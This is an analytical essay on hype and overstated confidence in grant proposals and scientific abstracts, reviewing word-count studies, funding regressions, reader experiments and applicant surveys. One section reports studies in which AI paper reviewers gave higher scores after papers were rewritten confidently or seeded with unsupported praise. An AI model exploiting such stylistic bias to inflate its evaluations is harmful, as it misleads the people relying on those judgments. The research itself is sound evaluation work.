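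Applicants can sell a project with overconfident claims as well as with adjectives, for example by writing that a protein "causes" kidney failure when the evidence shows only that it might. Linguists call the confidence a writer expresses in a claim epistemic stance, and measure it by counting hedges, such as "perhaps", and boosters, such as "clearly". Overstating confidence is closer to inflation in the strict sense than most hype is, because deleting "perhaps" changes what the sentence claims.

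Millar and colleagues summarize a companion study of stance in NIH applications from 1985 to 2020, which found that applicants became less tentative. They used "possibly", "probably" and "perhaps" less often and verbs such as "demonstrate", "establish" and "reveal" more often. In *Comparative analysis of epistemic stance in abstracts of published biomedical research*, Millar and Batalo then searched the abstracts of NIH-funded papers for 140 markers of stance and found broadly the same trends. "Appear", "seem" and "probably" declined, while "highlight", "likely" and "typically" increased.

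They interpret this as growing confidence, at least in part, but some of the evidence is ambiguous. "Likely" is often a hedge, and replacing "probably" with "likely" doesn't make a claim bolder. Scientists may also hedge less because larger samples and better instruments have given them better evidence. Counting hedges doesn't show whether their confidence is justified.

### Whether the language simply drifted

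Strong words may be spreading through English for reasons unrelated to grants. Millar and colleagues cite research showing that news reporting became more subjective and emotional over the same decades. Looking at academic writing outside grant applications helps separate any general change in English from the effects of competing for grants.

In *‘Our striking results demonstrate …’*, Hyland and Jiang (2021) studied 360 articles from leading journals in four fields, published in 1965, 1990 and 2015. They searched for about 400 promotional expressions collected from earlier research and reference works, and checked by hand that each use was promotional. The rate of hype per 10,000 words rose by 19% overall. It rose by about a third in biology and electrical engineering but hardly at all in sociology and applied linguistics, where hype had been common from the start.

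*Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (Halvorson, Wong and Feeley, 2024) applied the 139-word list to 112,916 abstracts from surgical journals. The average rose 136%, from 1.1 promotional words per abstract to 2.6. But the abstracts also became much longer, and the frequencies given for the eight groups imply that the words became only about 11% more common relative to the length of the text. If NIH abstracts also grew longer, that could explain some of the rise from 72% to 97% in the share with at least one promotional word.

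| Texts | Period | Words counted | Change relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded NIH abstracts | 1985–2020 | 139-word list | Roughly doubled |
| NIH funding calls | 1992–2020 | 139-word list | +41% |
| Orthopaedic abstracts | 1985–2020 | 139-word list | About +11% |
| Biology articles | 1965–2015 | About 400 expressions | +33% |
| Electrical engineering articles | 1965–2015 | About 400 expressions | +31% |
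| Sociology articles | 1965–2015 | About 400 expressions | +6% |
| Applied linguistics articles | 1965–2015 | About 400 expressions | +4% |

If English as a whole had drifted, the figures for sociology and linguistics should have changed too. They stayed nearly flat, which is evidence against drift as the main explanation, at least in its simplest form. The large increases in biology and engineering articles suggest that grant applications are not the only source of pressure. In biology, almost all of the increase came before 1990.

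The table does not prove that grant applicants are a special case. The 139 words were chosen because their frequency in NIH abstracts had changed, so they were bound to show more change in that archive than a list made in advance would. All of these texts were also written under competition, since researchers compete for journal space and readers too. A fairer test would need writing that nobody has to sell, such as laboratory manuals or internal reports.

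The orthopaedic figures also seem to contain a counting error. Halvorson and colleagues report that "dire" fell by 152 uses per million and "top" rose by 239, which is implausible for surgical abstracts. Their program probably counted both words when they appeared inside longer ones, such as "direct" and "postoperative". This matters for risk language because they report a 28% decline in ten "problem" words, but without "dire" the other nine would show a small increase.

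Evidence on confidence in articles is less consistent. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, examined 240 articles in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. Between 1960 and 2020, hedges (expressions of doubt) and boosters (expressions of certainty) together became 32.5% less common. Hedges fell by 37 to 40% in every field. Boosters declined clearly in education and history but not significantly in engineering or physics, so the balance in those two fields shifted toward certainty.

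That resembles the trend in NIH applications, but in fields where researchers mostly don't apply to the NIH, so at least some of the lost caution probably comes from a broader change in scientific style. The results depend heavily on which words researchers count, though. According to Yang and Guo, earlier work by Hyland and Jiang on the same four fields and the same half-century found a slight decline in boosters in biology. In their 2021 study, which used a different word list, boosters in biology rose by 29%.

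### Counts after 2020

There appears to be no published count of the 139 words in NIH abstracts after 2020. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), a study of US research grants, used the list for another purpose. It estimated how much of the text in NIH and NSF proposals came from AI, then repeated the analysis with the 139 words removed. The new estimates correlated at 0.95 or more with the old ones, so AI text evidently differs from human text in much more than its use of these adjectives.

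AI use in proposals rose sharply from 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. Anyone who extends the NIH series past that year will have to separate the words applicants chose from those the software introduced. The list may also miss newer vocabulary, because it contains only adjectives. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reports that the words that spread fastest in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared were mostly verbs, such as "delves" and "underscores".

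Politics would also complicate a count that ran past 2024. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study in which words about diversity became a quarter less common in newly awarded NIH grants between January 2024 and June 2025. Applicants may have changed their wording or their topics, or the agency may have funded different projects. "Diverse" is one of the 139 words and had become steadily more common for decades, so a fall in the total after 2024 would not necessarily mean that applicants had become more modest.

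## Comparing funded with rejected proposals

Researchers can only tell whether hype goes with success by comparing funded proposals with rejected ones, which funders usually keep confidential. The largest comparisons come from a group at Northwestern University, which obtained full proposals from the Novo Nordisk Foundation and from a university grant office. The group found that funded proposals contain slightly more promotional words than rejected ones, even when the applicants have similar track records.

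### Promotional words and funding decisions

Peng and colleagues analyzed 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the NSF. For each proposal, they calculated what percentage of its words are on the 139-word list. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of funding changes with that percentage when other factors stay the same. For the foundation's applicants, those factors included age, gender, past publications and citations, past applications and grants, the sum requested, and the proposal's length, readability and concreteness. The regression also allowed for differences between years, program areas and types of grant.

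At the foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with almost no promotional words to 21% for those where such words made up about 2% of the text, or about 57 words in a proposal of average length (2,859 words). That covers nearly the whole observed range. The NIH and NSF proposals, which the researchers analyzed together, showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern.

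Six months later, Qiu and colleagues published a second analysis, limited to medical research, of 9,096 proposals to the foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. They expressed the association as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of funding divided by the chance of rejection. An odds ratio of 1.47 per percentage point means that a proposal with 2% promotional words has 1.47 times the odds of an otherwise similar proposal with 1%. If the proposal with 1% had a 20% chance of funding (odds of 0.25), the one with 2% would have odds of 0.37, or a chance of about 27%.

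| Analysis | Proposals | Share funded | Odds ratio per percentage point of promotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: Novo Nordisk Foundation | 13,520 | 16.8% | 1.46 |
| Peng and colleagues: NIH and NSF | 3,210 | 24.0% | 1.34 (converted from their coefficient) |
| Qiu and colleagues: Novo Nordisk Foundation, medicine | 9,096 | 17.4% | 1.47 |
| Qiu and colleagues: NIH | 2,439 | 19.7% | 1.51 |

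The four similar ratios are weaker confirmation than they seem because they are not independent. The same four people wrote both papers, with one more colleague on the second, and one of the four works for the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Both papers use the same word list and the foundation's proposals from the same years, 2015 to 2022. Both also take their NIH proposals from Northwestern, so many proposals are probably in both analyses. The second paper shows that the result holds within medicine and with somewhat different controls, but another team would have to repeat the comparison with other proposals to confirm it. The NIH estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.11, so the true association could be slight or a doubling of the odds.

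### How much difference a few words make

Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), an article from Northwestern's business school, reports that scientists who used promotional language were up to twice as likely to win support. On average, though, funded and rejected proposals differed only slightly. In Qiu and colleagues' data, promotional words made up 0.93% of funded NIH proposals and 0.89% of rejected ones, a difference of about three words in an average proposal of 8,452 words. In the foundation's shorter proposals, the difference is about one word.

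The odds ratios look large because a whole percentage point is a large change. An average applicant would have to double their promotional words to make it, adding about 28 to a foundation proposal or 85 to an NIH proposal. A more realistic change is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much proposals differ, which here is about 0.4 percentage points, or 11 words in a foundation proposal. Raising 1.47 to the power of 0.4 gives 1.17, so the odds increase by 17%, and a 17.4% chance of funding becomes about 19.7%. If the words caused the whole increase, about 43 applicants would have to add them for one more to win a grant.

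An applicant might still want those 2.3 percentage points, since adding 11 adjectives takes a few minutes. But an applicant's record is much more strongly associated with funding. In the second paper's foundation data, applicants who had already won the most grants from the foundation had about 2.5 times the comparison group's odds of being funded.

Kellogg Insight overstates the association between promotional words and funding. It describes the step from 1% to 2% promotional words as a 46% increase in the likelihood of funding, but 46% is the increase in the odds. The predicted chance rises by a little over a third, from 14.8% to about 20%. Peng and colleagues also point out that the 14.8% they predict for a proposal with the median share of promotional words is below the foundation's actual funding rate of 16.8%. This gap is probably a product of the method, not a sign that ordinary wording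 is a handicap. If the regression describes an applicant who is average in every respect, that person's chance will usually be below the average chance, because a minority of very strong applicants pull the average up.

### Whether the words caused the success

Applicants may use stronger words because their projects are better. The regressions control for an applicant's past, but two applicants with identical records can have very different ideas. Someone whose pilot study has just produced a striking result has good reason to write "striking" or "exciting", and also has a better chance of funding. Skilled writers may also use more vivid adjectives and get funded more often because they explain their methods better. A readability formula would not detect the better explanation, since it mainly measures the length of words and sentences.

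Funded proposals would contain stronger language than rejected ones even if reviewers saw through all the hype. If every applicant exaggerates by the same amount, the best projects still make the strongest claims and still win. Comparing funded with rejected proposals therefore can't distinguish a system in which hype wins grants from one in which everyone exaggerates and no one gains an advantage.

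The word list makes the problem worse because some of its words, such as "multidisciplinary", "international", "experienced" and "reproducible", describe things a funder may want. If a foundation prefers teams that combine several disciplines, "multidisciplinary" will be more common in the proposals it funds, even if reviewers ignore the word and look at the list of staff. Peng and colleagues checked whether errors in the list affected their result by counting each word only once per proposal and by dropping up to 20% of the words at random. The association became weaker but remained. Dropping words at random can show whether a result depends on a few of them, but not whether neutral uses throughout the list are responsible. Comparing words such as "incredible" with words such as "multidisciplinary" would be more informative.

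Confounding could also hide a real benefit. Applicants with weak projects may compensate with hype, which would make hype look less effective than it is. In the foundation data of Qiu and colleagues, the odds ratio rose from 1.32 to about 1.47 when they added the controls. One likely reason is that applicants who asked for large sums used more promotional words but succeeded less often, which hid part of the association. The increase makes it less likely that the measured factors, such as past success, explain the result. It provides little evidence about project quality, which nobody measured.

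All the NIH proposals came from one university, so reviewers' preference for famous institutions can't explain the difference between funded and rejected proposals. But colleagues often share a grant office and copy one another's successful proposals, so their writing habits may be unusual. They also applied for and won NIH grants under favorable conditions. In the first paper, their average NIH award was $825,000, compared with $466,000 nationally. Reviewers might be less tolerant of the word "groundbreaking" from an applicant at a little-known college.

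Qiu and colleagues were inconsistent about causation. They wrote that promotional language "can increase the odds of being funded over 50%", which suggests that applicants could improve their chances by using it. They then called for causal analyses, including experiments and studies of how panels reach decisions. The first paper includes a word-substitution test, but software rather than reviewers judged the altered proposals.

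### Whether promotional words mark better projects

The Northwestern researchers don't think hype deceives reviewers. Qiu and colleagues describe promotional language as "not mainly rhetorical in nature" and more a reflection of how innovative a project is. Brian Uzzi, the senior author of both papers, told Kellogg Insight that scientists use it "in a judicious way that reflects the true innovativeness of their work". He thinks promotional words draw reviewers' attention to something real that they might otherwise miss, as someone walking through a forest might step over animal tracks without noticing them. Asked whether scientists should deliberately use more of this language for innovative research, Uzzi said yes.

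The main evidence for this view is a novelty score that Peng and colleagues calculated from the references in 11,550 of the foundation proposals. They compared each pair of journals cited together in a proposal with how often that pair would occur by chance in published research, and counted pairs that rarely occur together as novel. Novelty scores tended to be 1.4 points higher for each additional percentage point of promotional words in a proposal.

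This relationship is weak. Kellogg Insight reports that proposals with 2% promotional words were 54% more innovative than average, but that figure compares the regression's prediction for them, 12.3, with the median score of all proposals, 7.99. The regression predicts 11.0 for a proposal with 1% promotional words, so doubling the share to 2% is associated with a score about 12% higher. A difference of one standard deviation in promotional words corresponds to about 0.6 points, while half of all proposals are more than 6 points from the median. A reviewer who counted promotional words would therefore learn almost nothing about how unusual a particular proposal's references were.

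Novelty also can't explain why promotional proposals won more often, because Peng and colleagues found no significant association between the novelty score and funding. Uzzi's account could still be right if reviewers distrust novel projects and strong words help overcome that distrust. Researchers could test this by checking whether promotional words help novel proposals more than conventional ones. In any case, unusual references are different from merit, since a proposal can combine distant fields badly and an excellent experiment can cite only the standard journals of its own field.

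Peng and colleagues have better evidence from what happened after funding. They compared the promotional language in proposals that the foundation funded with the impact factors of the journals that published the results. An impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for projects whose proposals contained 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. The projects with 2% also produced about one more paper.

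The most promotional funded proposals did better than the plainer ones. This counts against the simplest version of the story, in which reviewers are fooled. If hype had pushed many poor projects past them, the plainer proposals, which had to win on quality, should have done better. But journal editors read promotional language too, and a scientist who sells a proposal well can probably sell a paper. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (2025) examined more than 130,000 abstracts from three leading journals over thirty years and found that about two more promotional words in an abstract of average length went with up to 14% more citations a year. This is also a correlation, so it can't show whether the words attracted the citations or the better papers contained more of the words. But if promotion does attract editors and readers,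 success in journals partly measures promotion and isn't an independent check on merit.

Uzzi's advice also couldn't raise the overall success rate. If every applicant to the foundation doubled their promotional words, about 17% would still win. Few of the proposals used promotional words for more than 2% of their text, so there is little evidence about whether a proposal can have too many.

### Who uses the most promotional language

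Age had one of the strongest associations with wording in the foundation proposals that Qiu and colleagues examined. Promotional words made up 1.2% of the text for the youngest applicants and 0.8% for the oldest, a gap ten times the average difference between funded and rejected proposals. Younger scientists may have more to gain from a first large grant, or they may have learned to write when hype was already common. The proposals span only eight years, so the comparison can't show whether people write more plainly as they get older.

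Applicants who requested the largest sums used a higher share of promotional words (1.1%) than those who requested the smallest (0.9%). Costly-talk theory predicts this, since a larger grant makes exaggeration more worthwhile. But larger projects may also be more important, and their applicants have more to justify.

Men used slightly more promotional words than women (1.0% against 0.9%), although there was no significant difference in the youngest group. In a commentary that the journal published with the second paper, the pediatrician Maya Iyer and the radiation oncologist Reshma Jagsi argued against simply telling women to promote their work more. According to Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024), they cited research in which people saw women who promoted themselves as less likeable and harder to work with. Senior women may have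 learned from experience to avoid self-promotion. Iyer and Jagsi wanted researchers to find out whether reviewers ask women more often than men to soften their language, and they called for funders and universities to address the bias that discourages women from using promotional language.

They object to the advice rather than the statistics, but the statistics also suggest that the advice would achieve little. At an odds ratio of 1.47, increasing the share of promotional words by a tenth of a percentage point raises a 17.4% chance of funding to about 18%. Even that small gain assumes that women would benefit as much from a promotional word as men do, which Iyer and Jagsi have reason to doubt. The 2025 study of abstracts found no significant evidence that promotional language narrows the gap between men and women in citations and public attention.

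### Style and breadth of wording

Peter van den Besselaar and Charlie Mom studied features of writing other than hype in applications for European Research Council Starting Grants, which pay early-career scientists up to €1.5 million over five years. In *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* (2022), they report that several of these features were associated with higher scores and, through the scores, with funding. They also report that style explained a moderate share of the differences in scores. The higher-scoring applications had longer sentences, more jargon and a strong narrative, according to Times Higher Education's *How to write a grant application?* (2022).

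David Markowitz found nearly the opposite in NSF grant abstracts. Projects received more money if their abstracts had a simpler, more story-like style with many pronouns, as Route Fifty's *Text analysis of thousands of grant abstracts shows that writing style matters* (2019) explains. The data included only funded projects, so the result concerns the size of a grant, not the chance of getting one. Markowitz warned that the association might not be causal and should not be treated as a way to rescue a marginal proposal. Large and small NSF grants often support different kinds of work, which may call for different kinds of abstract.

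Both results link telling a story to funding, but they differ on plain writing. In the Northwestern data, readability had little or no association with funding. Applicants would therefore get different advice on style depending on the funder, which suggests that each result partly reflects the fields, applicants and kinds of grant involved.

A third team, Julian Kolev, Yuly Fuentes-Medel and Fiona Murray, analyzed 6,794 proposals that US-based researchers submitted to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Unusually, the foundation's reviewers judged proposals without knowing who had written them. The team classed words as narrow if they were concentrated in certain research topics and broad if they were about equally common in all of them. The results can be surprising. ZME Science reports that "community" and "health" counted as narrow and "bacteria" and "detection" as broad. Reviewers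 favored proposals with broad words, and men used those words more often than women did.

Because review was anonymous, reviewers could not reward a famous name, as they might at other funders. They must have responded to something in the proposal itself, but that could have been the idea rather than the wording, because an applicant with a widely applicable idea will naturally describe it in broader terms. Kolev was skeptical of the reviewers' preference because they appeared to favor language that doesn't necessarily lead to better research. Kolev told ZME Science that narrower, more technical language is probably the right basis for evaluating research. The team hesitated to recommend that women write more like men and suggested that funders examine their reviewers' biases instead.

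The Gates result is closer to evidence about strategic framing, because a broad word like "bacteria" is not hype. If reviewers reward broad descriptions, applicants have a reason to present a specific project, such as a test for one strain of bacteria, as a general solution.

The Gates Foundation finding may not apply to most funders. *Ungendered writing* (Horbach, Schneider and Sainte-Marie, 2022) concluded that writing styles are unlikely to explain differences between men's and women's funding rates in the natural and technical sciences. Wording may have mattered more at the Gates Foundation because its reviewers didn't know who the applicants were.

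## Experiments on readers

Experimenters can test whether promotional words themselves win grants by giving readers the same content in different wording. Few have done this with hype, and apparently nobody has done it with real proposals and real grant reviewers. The closest evidence comes from software, students, clinicians and AI reviewers.

### Replacing promotional words with neutral ones

Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in all 16,730 proposals in their sample with neutral synonyms. A graduate student who had worked in a university grant office chose the synonyms from a dictionary, about 13 per word, and a program picked one at random for each replacement. "A unique and key aspect", for example, became "a specific and central aspect". SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, then estimated how positive the sentences sounded. The researchers repeated this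 100 times for each proposal.

Replacing every promotional word lowered the positive-sentiment score in 92% of the NIH proposals and 88% of the NSF ones. Replacing a quarter of them lowered it in more than two-thirds. These percentages don't show how far the scores fell, and with 100 repetitions, a tiny but consistent drop counts as statistically significant.

No human reviewers took part. The researchers had trained the model on 1,021 sentences that three people labeled as positive, neutral or negative. Words like "revolutionary" sound positive almost by definition, so the drop was close to guaranteed and is weak evidence about funding decisions. Some replacements also made the English worse or changed the meaning. "Imperative need" became "necessary need", and "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation".

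In a regression that included both promotional words and sentiment, Peng and colleagues also found that only the words predicted funding. This suggests that if the words help, they don't do so by making proposals sound more positive, although the model's measure of sentiment may be too crude to show such an effect. Kellogg Insight describes the software test as simulating how removing promotional language would affect a proposal's success, but the software never estimated success. The researchers call the algorithm a surrogate for human responses and hope that others will run direct causal tests.

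### Adding hype to abstracts

Neil Millar, who led the word counts in NIH abstracts, and Brian Budgell have run the most direct tests on people. In a pilot study, *Impact of hype on clinicians’ evaluation of trials* (2023), they took four hype-free abstracts of clinical trials in spinal care and added six words or phrases to each, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Twelve chiropractors who taught at a Canadian college each read two original and two hyped abstracts, never both versions of the same one, and rated them from 0 to 10.

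| What the chiropractors rated | Original abstracts | Hyped abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the findings | 6.67 | 6.29 | −0.38 |
| Rigor of the study | 6.12 | 6.08 | −0.04 |
| Novelty of the study | 5.50 | 6.46 | +0.96 |
| Competence of the researchers | 6.46 | 6.12 | −0.34 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. (The published table gives larger differences for novelty and competence, but these don't match the averages in the same table.) Only the novelty rating rose, and the reason may not be hype. One of the added phrases, "This is the first study to", is a factual claim that, if true, gives readers information about the study's novelty. The chiropractors also remembered little of the hype. They saw 144 added words or phrases in total and mentioned seven when asked what they recalled or considered strengths.

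The larger trial recruits chiropractic students in the UK, the US and Canada. Millar and Budgell presented interim results in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature* at a 2025 congress on peer review. By January 2025, 36 students had rated four abstracts on the same four questions. The estimated effect of hype was 0.067 points, which was not significant. The effect on novelty did not differ significantly from the effect on the other ratings. If 0.067 is the effect on the model's baseline rating, as is usual, the estimate for novelty was about 0.6 points, in the same direction as in the pilot. The final results do not appear to have been published.

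With 36 students, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1 point between versions. This estimate assumes that ratings varied as much as in the pilot, where the standard deviation was about 2.1 points, and that each student read two abstracts in each version, giving 72 ratings per version for each question. The detectable difference falls to about 0.7 points if half the variation comes from differences in students' strictness and abstracts' quality, because the analysis removes that part.

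At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2% promotional words was associated with a rise in the chance of funding from 11% to 21%. If scores follow a bell curve and the highest ones win, the words would have to raise a proposal's score by about 0.4 standard deviations to cause that whole rise, or about 0.9 points on the students' scale. The trial used a similar proportion, with six phrases in an abstract of about 265 words, so it had a fair chance of detecting an effect that large, but it found almost no effect. This is weak evidence against the words causing the whole association, since students rating trials of back treatments may not respond as grant reviewers do.

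The trial is much less informative about the change an applicant might realistically make. Adding 11 promotional words to a foundation proposal is associated with a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on the students' scale. Detecting a shift that small would take roughly 550 to 1,100 students. The pilot's estimate that 45 participants would be enough was calculated as if the true effect on novelty were as large as the one observed.

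### Trials of spin

Researchers who changed the account of a trial's results, not just the adjectives, have often found larger effects. In the best-known experiment, published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave 300 clinicians an abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant, either with the original spin or rewritten without it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, reports that readers of the spun versions rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a 0-to-10 scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. Apparently they noticed that something was wrong but didn't fully correct for it.

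Boutron's team had changed several sections of each abstract, including which secondary results it reported. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate the effect of the conclusion. They randomized 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read an abstract with either an overstated conclusion or a plain one, and both versions gave the main results. The physicians' ratings of the treatment hardly differed (0.07 points, confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42), but those who read the overstated conclusion rated that conclusion almost a full point less valid. Some of the overstatement was mild, however. One of the five overstated conclusions included the fact that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms.

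Later trials mostly agree with Boutron's. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) found that removing the spin from an abstract made physiotherapists moderately less confident in the treatment. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* found that, among 900 patients and caregivers, those who read a news story with spin expected more benefit from the treatment.

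The largest effect comes from Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*. They invented a trial of two back-pain drugs and asked 297 people, mostly French health students, how much they agreed that one drug was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the result narrowly missed statistical significance, the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it. The spun abstract contained phrases like "much better", but it also had a different title, left out the statement that the difference was not significant, and added favorable results for women and for patients who took their medication. The experiment can't show which changes persuaded people.

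Spin and hype may affect readers differently. A reader can ignore an adjective and still have all the facts, but a spun abstract may omit the fact that would correct the impression, or place it among more favorable ones. The physicians in Shinohara's trial could see the main results, and they discounted the conclusion. Grant reviewers often can't check claims this way because the project has no results yet. An exaggerated prediction of what a project will achieve may therefore mislead them more than the word "groundbreaking" does, although none of these trials tested predictions.

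### Experiments with grant reviewers

*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) describes an experiment in which the Dutch Research Council withheld full proposals from some panelists, a more drastic change than rewording them. The experiment used 182 applications for €800,000 grants in the social sciences and humanities. The council recruited 41 extra panelists, whose scores did not affect funding. About half read the applicant's CV and the full proposal, and the others read the CV and a one-paragraph summary.

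If the proposals mattered, panelists who had read them should have agreed more often with the regular panel. Panelists with the full text ranked any two applications in the same order as a regular panelist 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for panelists without it and 50% for guessing. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few panelists that it could have missed a moderate one. Even two panelists who had both read the full proposals agreed on which was better only 53.4% of the time.

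If thousands of words of proposal text barely change a ranking, a few adjectives probably don't change it much either. But the panelists without the full text still read a summary, where promotional words may have the most influence. The measure also concerns agreement between panelists, and hype could decide individual scores without increasing agreement if it impresses some reviewers and irritates others.

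Forscher and colleagues (2019) came closer to the right design. They had reviewers evaluate real NIH proposals as in the first round of review, and varied only the applicant's apparent race and gender. They noted that some groups might be funded less often because they use less bold language, but their experiment did not vary the language.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can have them review several versions of hundreds of documents. The existing tests use scientific papers rather than grant proposals. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers* (2025), a small test, found that an AI reviewer gave a paper higher scores after researchers inserted unsupported praise into its main sections.

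Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, ran a far larger test with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. An AI model, instructed to preserve the scientific content, rewrote each paper in a confident and a hesitant style. Six other models then reviewed both versions. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one. Yet its scores for the original papers matched human reviewers' scores at least as well as those matched one another. A funder could therefore find that an AI reviewer agrees well with human reviewers and still miss its bias toward confident writing.

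All six models scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. One reason for this difference is that the rewriting changed hedges far more than boosters. The hesitant papers contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, while boosters rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident ones. In a follow-up on three models, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three, but removing boosters significantly lowered only the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

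An applicant facing such a reviewer would therefore gain more by deleting "perhaps" than by adding "clearly". The models weren't necessarily wrong to respond to hedging, because a paper that calls a result likely claims less than one that calls it established. But both versions had the same evidence, and the hedges were added in the rewriting, not by the scientists.

*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found instead that AI reviewers gave papers lower scores on average after researchers altered the wording, framing or emphasis of the abstracts. But papers with low initial scores were much more likely to gain. Some of that gain would occur without any rewording, since a paper with an unluckily low first score tends to do better when reviewed again. If the rewording caused the rest, an average across all papers could hide a benefit to weak applicants,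 who have the most to gain from hype.

### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would use real proposals and real reviewers, and assign the wording at random. With the applicants' permission, an editor would prepare a plain and a promotional version of each proposal. A specialist in the field who didn't know the purpose would then check that both versions made the same factual claims with the same confidence. "The first study to" is a factual claim, so it would have to appear in both versions or in neither. Each reviewer would read some plain and some promotional proposals, but never both versions of the same one. As in the Dutch experiment, these reviewers would work alongside the regular panel, so that the editing couldn't cause any applicant to lose a grant.

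The main outcome would be the overall score. Reviewers would also score importance and feasibility separately, since hype might raise one and lower the other. Some panels should meet and vote, to show whether any effect remains after discussion.

An experiment would need about 180 reviews to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is large enough to explain the whole range at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and about 4,200 to detect the realistic effect of 0.09. Those 4,200 reviews would be a lot of extra work for reviewers, but they are only about 4% of the critiques that the NIH collects in a single round.

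Mixing plain and promotional versions in the same panel would show whether an applicant gains by using hype when others don't. To learn what happens if everyone stops, the funder would also need some panels that saw only plain versions and others that saw only promotional versions of the same proposals. If hype raised scores in the mixed panels but the plain and promotional panels chose the same winners, applicants would be using hype only to keep up with each other. If the winners differed by more than two panels normally disagree, hype would be changing which science gets funded. Following the projects for several years could then show which panels had chosen better.

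## What applicants say they do

Inflation is the gap between what applicants claim and what they believe. Only applicants know what they believe, so word counts, funding records and experiments on readers can't measure inflation directly. Several researchers have therefore asked applicants about it in surveys, interviews and group sessions, most of them anonymous. Many applicants admitted exaggerating, and many blamed the way funders and universities treat them.

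### A survey in Flanders

Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, surveyed people linked to the Research Foundation–Flanders, the main research funder in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The foundation funded about one in five project applications in 2021. It emailed the survey to 748 panel members and 1,000 randomly chosen reviewers, and advertised it in a newsletter that goes to applicants. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result. They kept 704 responses, 541 from people who had applied for grants in the previous ten years.

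Survey respondents rated how often they had done various things that codes of research conduct discourage, from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always). The most common was overstating confidence in a proposal's predictions. About 75% of applicants rated it 2 or higher, which the researchers counted as "at least sometimes", and 28% rated it 4 or higher, which they counted as regularly. 21% regularly made improper use of money left at the end of a project, and 19% of reviewers regularly put too little effort into a review. Of the 496 people who answered all the questions about applying and reviewing, only 12 reported none of the practices.

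These answers are more direct evidence of exaggeration than any word count, because respondents had to compare what they wrote with what they believed. But the points between 1 and 7 had no labels. Someone who oversold one proposal in ten years might choose 2 and be counted in the 75%, and a 4 could mean half the time to one person and a few times to another. The answers also don't show how much applicants exaggerated, so someone who wrote "we will" instead of "we expect to" counts the same as someone who promised a cure.

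Conix and colleagues think respondents may have understated their misconduct because the survey told them the practices were questionable. They point out that overstating confidence has few or no consequences and that many researchers may not consider it wrong. Costly-talk theory predicts a lot of exaggeration under those conditions. The sample could bias the figures in either direction. Nobody knows how many people saw the newsletter, and those with grievances about grants may have been keener to respond.

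Life and biomedical scientists were more likely than others to report some questionable practice. They had also submitted more applications (typically 11 to 20 in ten years, compared with 6 to 10 for the whole sample) and more often lacked money for research. Conix and colleagues suggest that intense competition may be the reason, but people who write more applications also have more chances to exaggerate.

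### Statements of future impact

Some funders ask applicants to predict how their research will benefit society. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) reports interviews with 50 academics in the UK and Australia about these impact statements. At the time, the UK's research councils required one in every application, but they have since dropped the requirement. The Australian Research Council asked for a short one. The interviewees were senior academics at two research-intensive universities, in fields from the arts to the physical sciences. Some had written impact statements and some had reviewed them.

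The two researchers summarized the interviews in *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, published in The Conversation. Interviewees called the predictions "charades", "illusions" and "made up stories". A UK professor said of overclaiming: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." The problem was worst in fields such as theoretical physics, aesthetics and literary theory, where it is hard to say who outside a university would use the results.

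Interviewees said they embellished because grants were scarce and applicants had to predict how their research would benefit the public, even when they had no basis for a prediction. Many agreed that research should contribute to the public good and objected only to having to forecast how. Universities also pressed their staff to bring in money. An Australian professor said that academics too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department. Some interviewees felt guilty about what they wrote, while others considered it a justified means to an end.

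Pressure from universities makes it harder to infer a funder's incentives from applicants' behavior. A funder could rewrite its application form and still receive inflated claims from people whose jobs depend on grant money.

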